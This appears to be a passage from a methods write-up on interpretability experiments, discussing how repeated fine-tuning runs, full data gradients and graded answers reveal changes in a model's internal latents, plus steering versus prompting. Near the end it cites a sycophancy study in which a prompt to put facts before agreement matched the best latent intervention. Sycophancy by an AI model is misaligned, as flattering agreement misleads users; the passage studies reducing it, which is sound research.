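Repeating the training runs at both ends of the gradient is the best way to find out whether a change is real. A latent passes the simplest test if every run at one end has a higher mean than every run at the other. With four runs at each end, a latent would pass by chance 2.9% of the time, which is still about 940 of Llama's 32,768 latents. With ten at each end, fewer than one would pass by chance. A project like MoRFI could manage these 20 runs, since its 35 fixed-length runs per base model used as much training as 21 runs of 50 epochs. The test is strict and will miss weaker effects, so a test that also uses the size of the change may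 be better when runs are few.

A full gradient is worth running when the intermediate levels matter. A developer deciding how much unreliable data to tolerate needs to know whether a latent starts to change at 5% or 50% unreliable data, which can't be determined from the two ends alone. The series should include repeated runs at both ends to show how much of the change is noise.

If the property belongs to the text and a model can express it to different degrees in its writing, graded answers are an alternative that needs no fine-tuning. A researcher can therefore easily add levels or repeat the experiment with new prompts. Graded answers show how one model represents the property, but they don't show what training changed.

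None of these designs suits a concept whose values have no order, such as animals or countries. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for finding such concepts in four models. They found that a flat region of several dimensions, placed away from the origin, steered more reliably than a single direction, mostly because of where the region was placed.

A researcher who only wants to change a model's behaviour should try a prompt first, because none of the methods that Appapogu and colleagues tested consistently beat prompting. In the sycophancy study, a short instruction to put facts before agreement scored 0.33, the same as the best set of latents.
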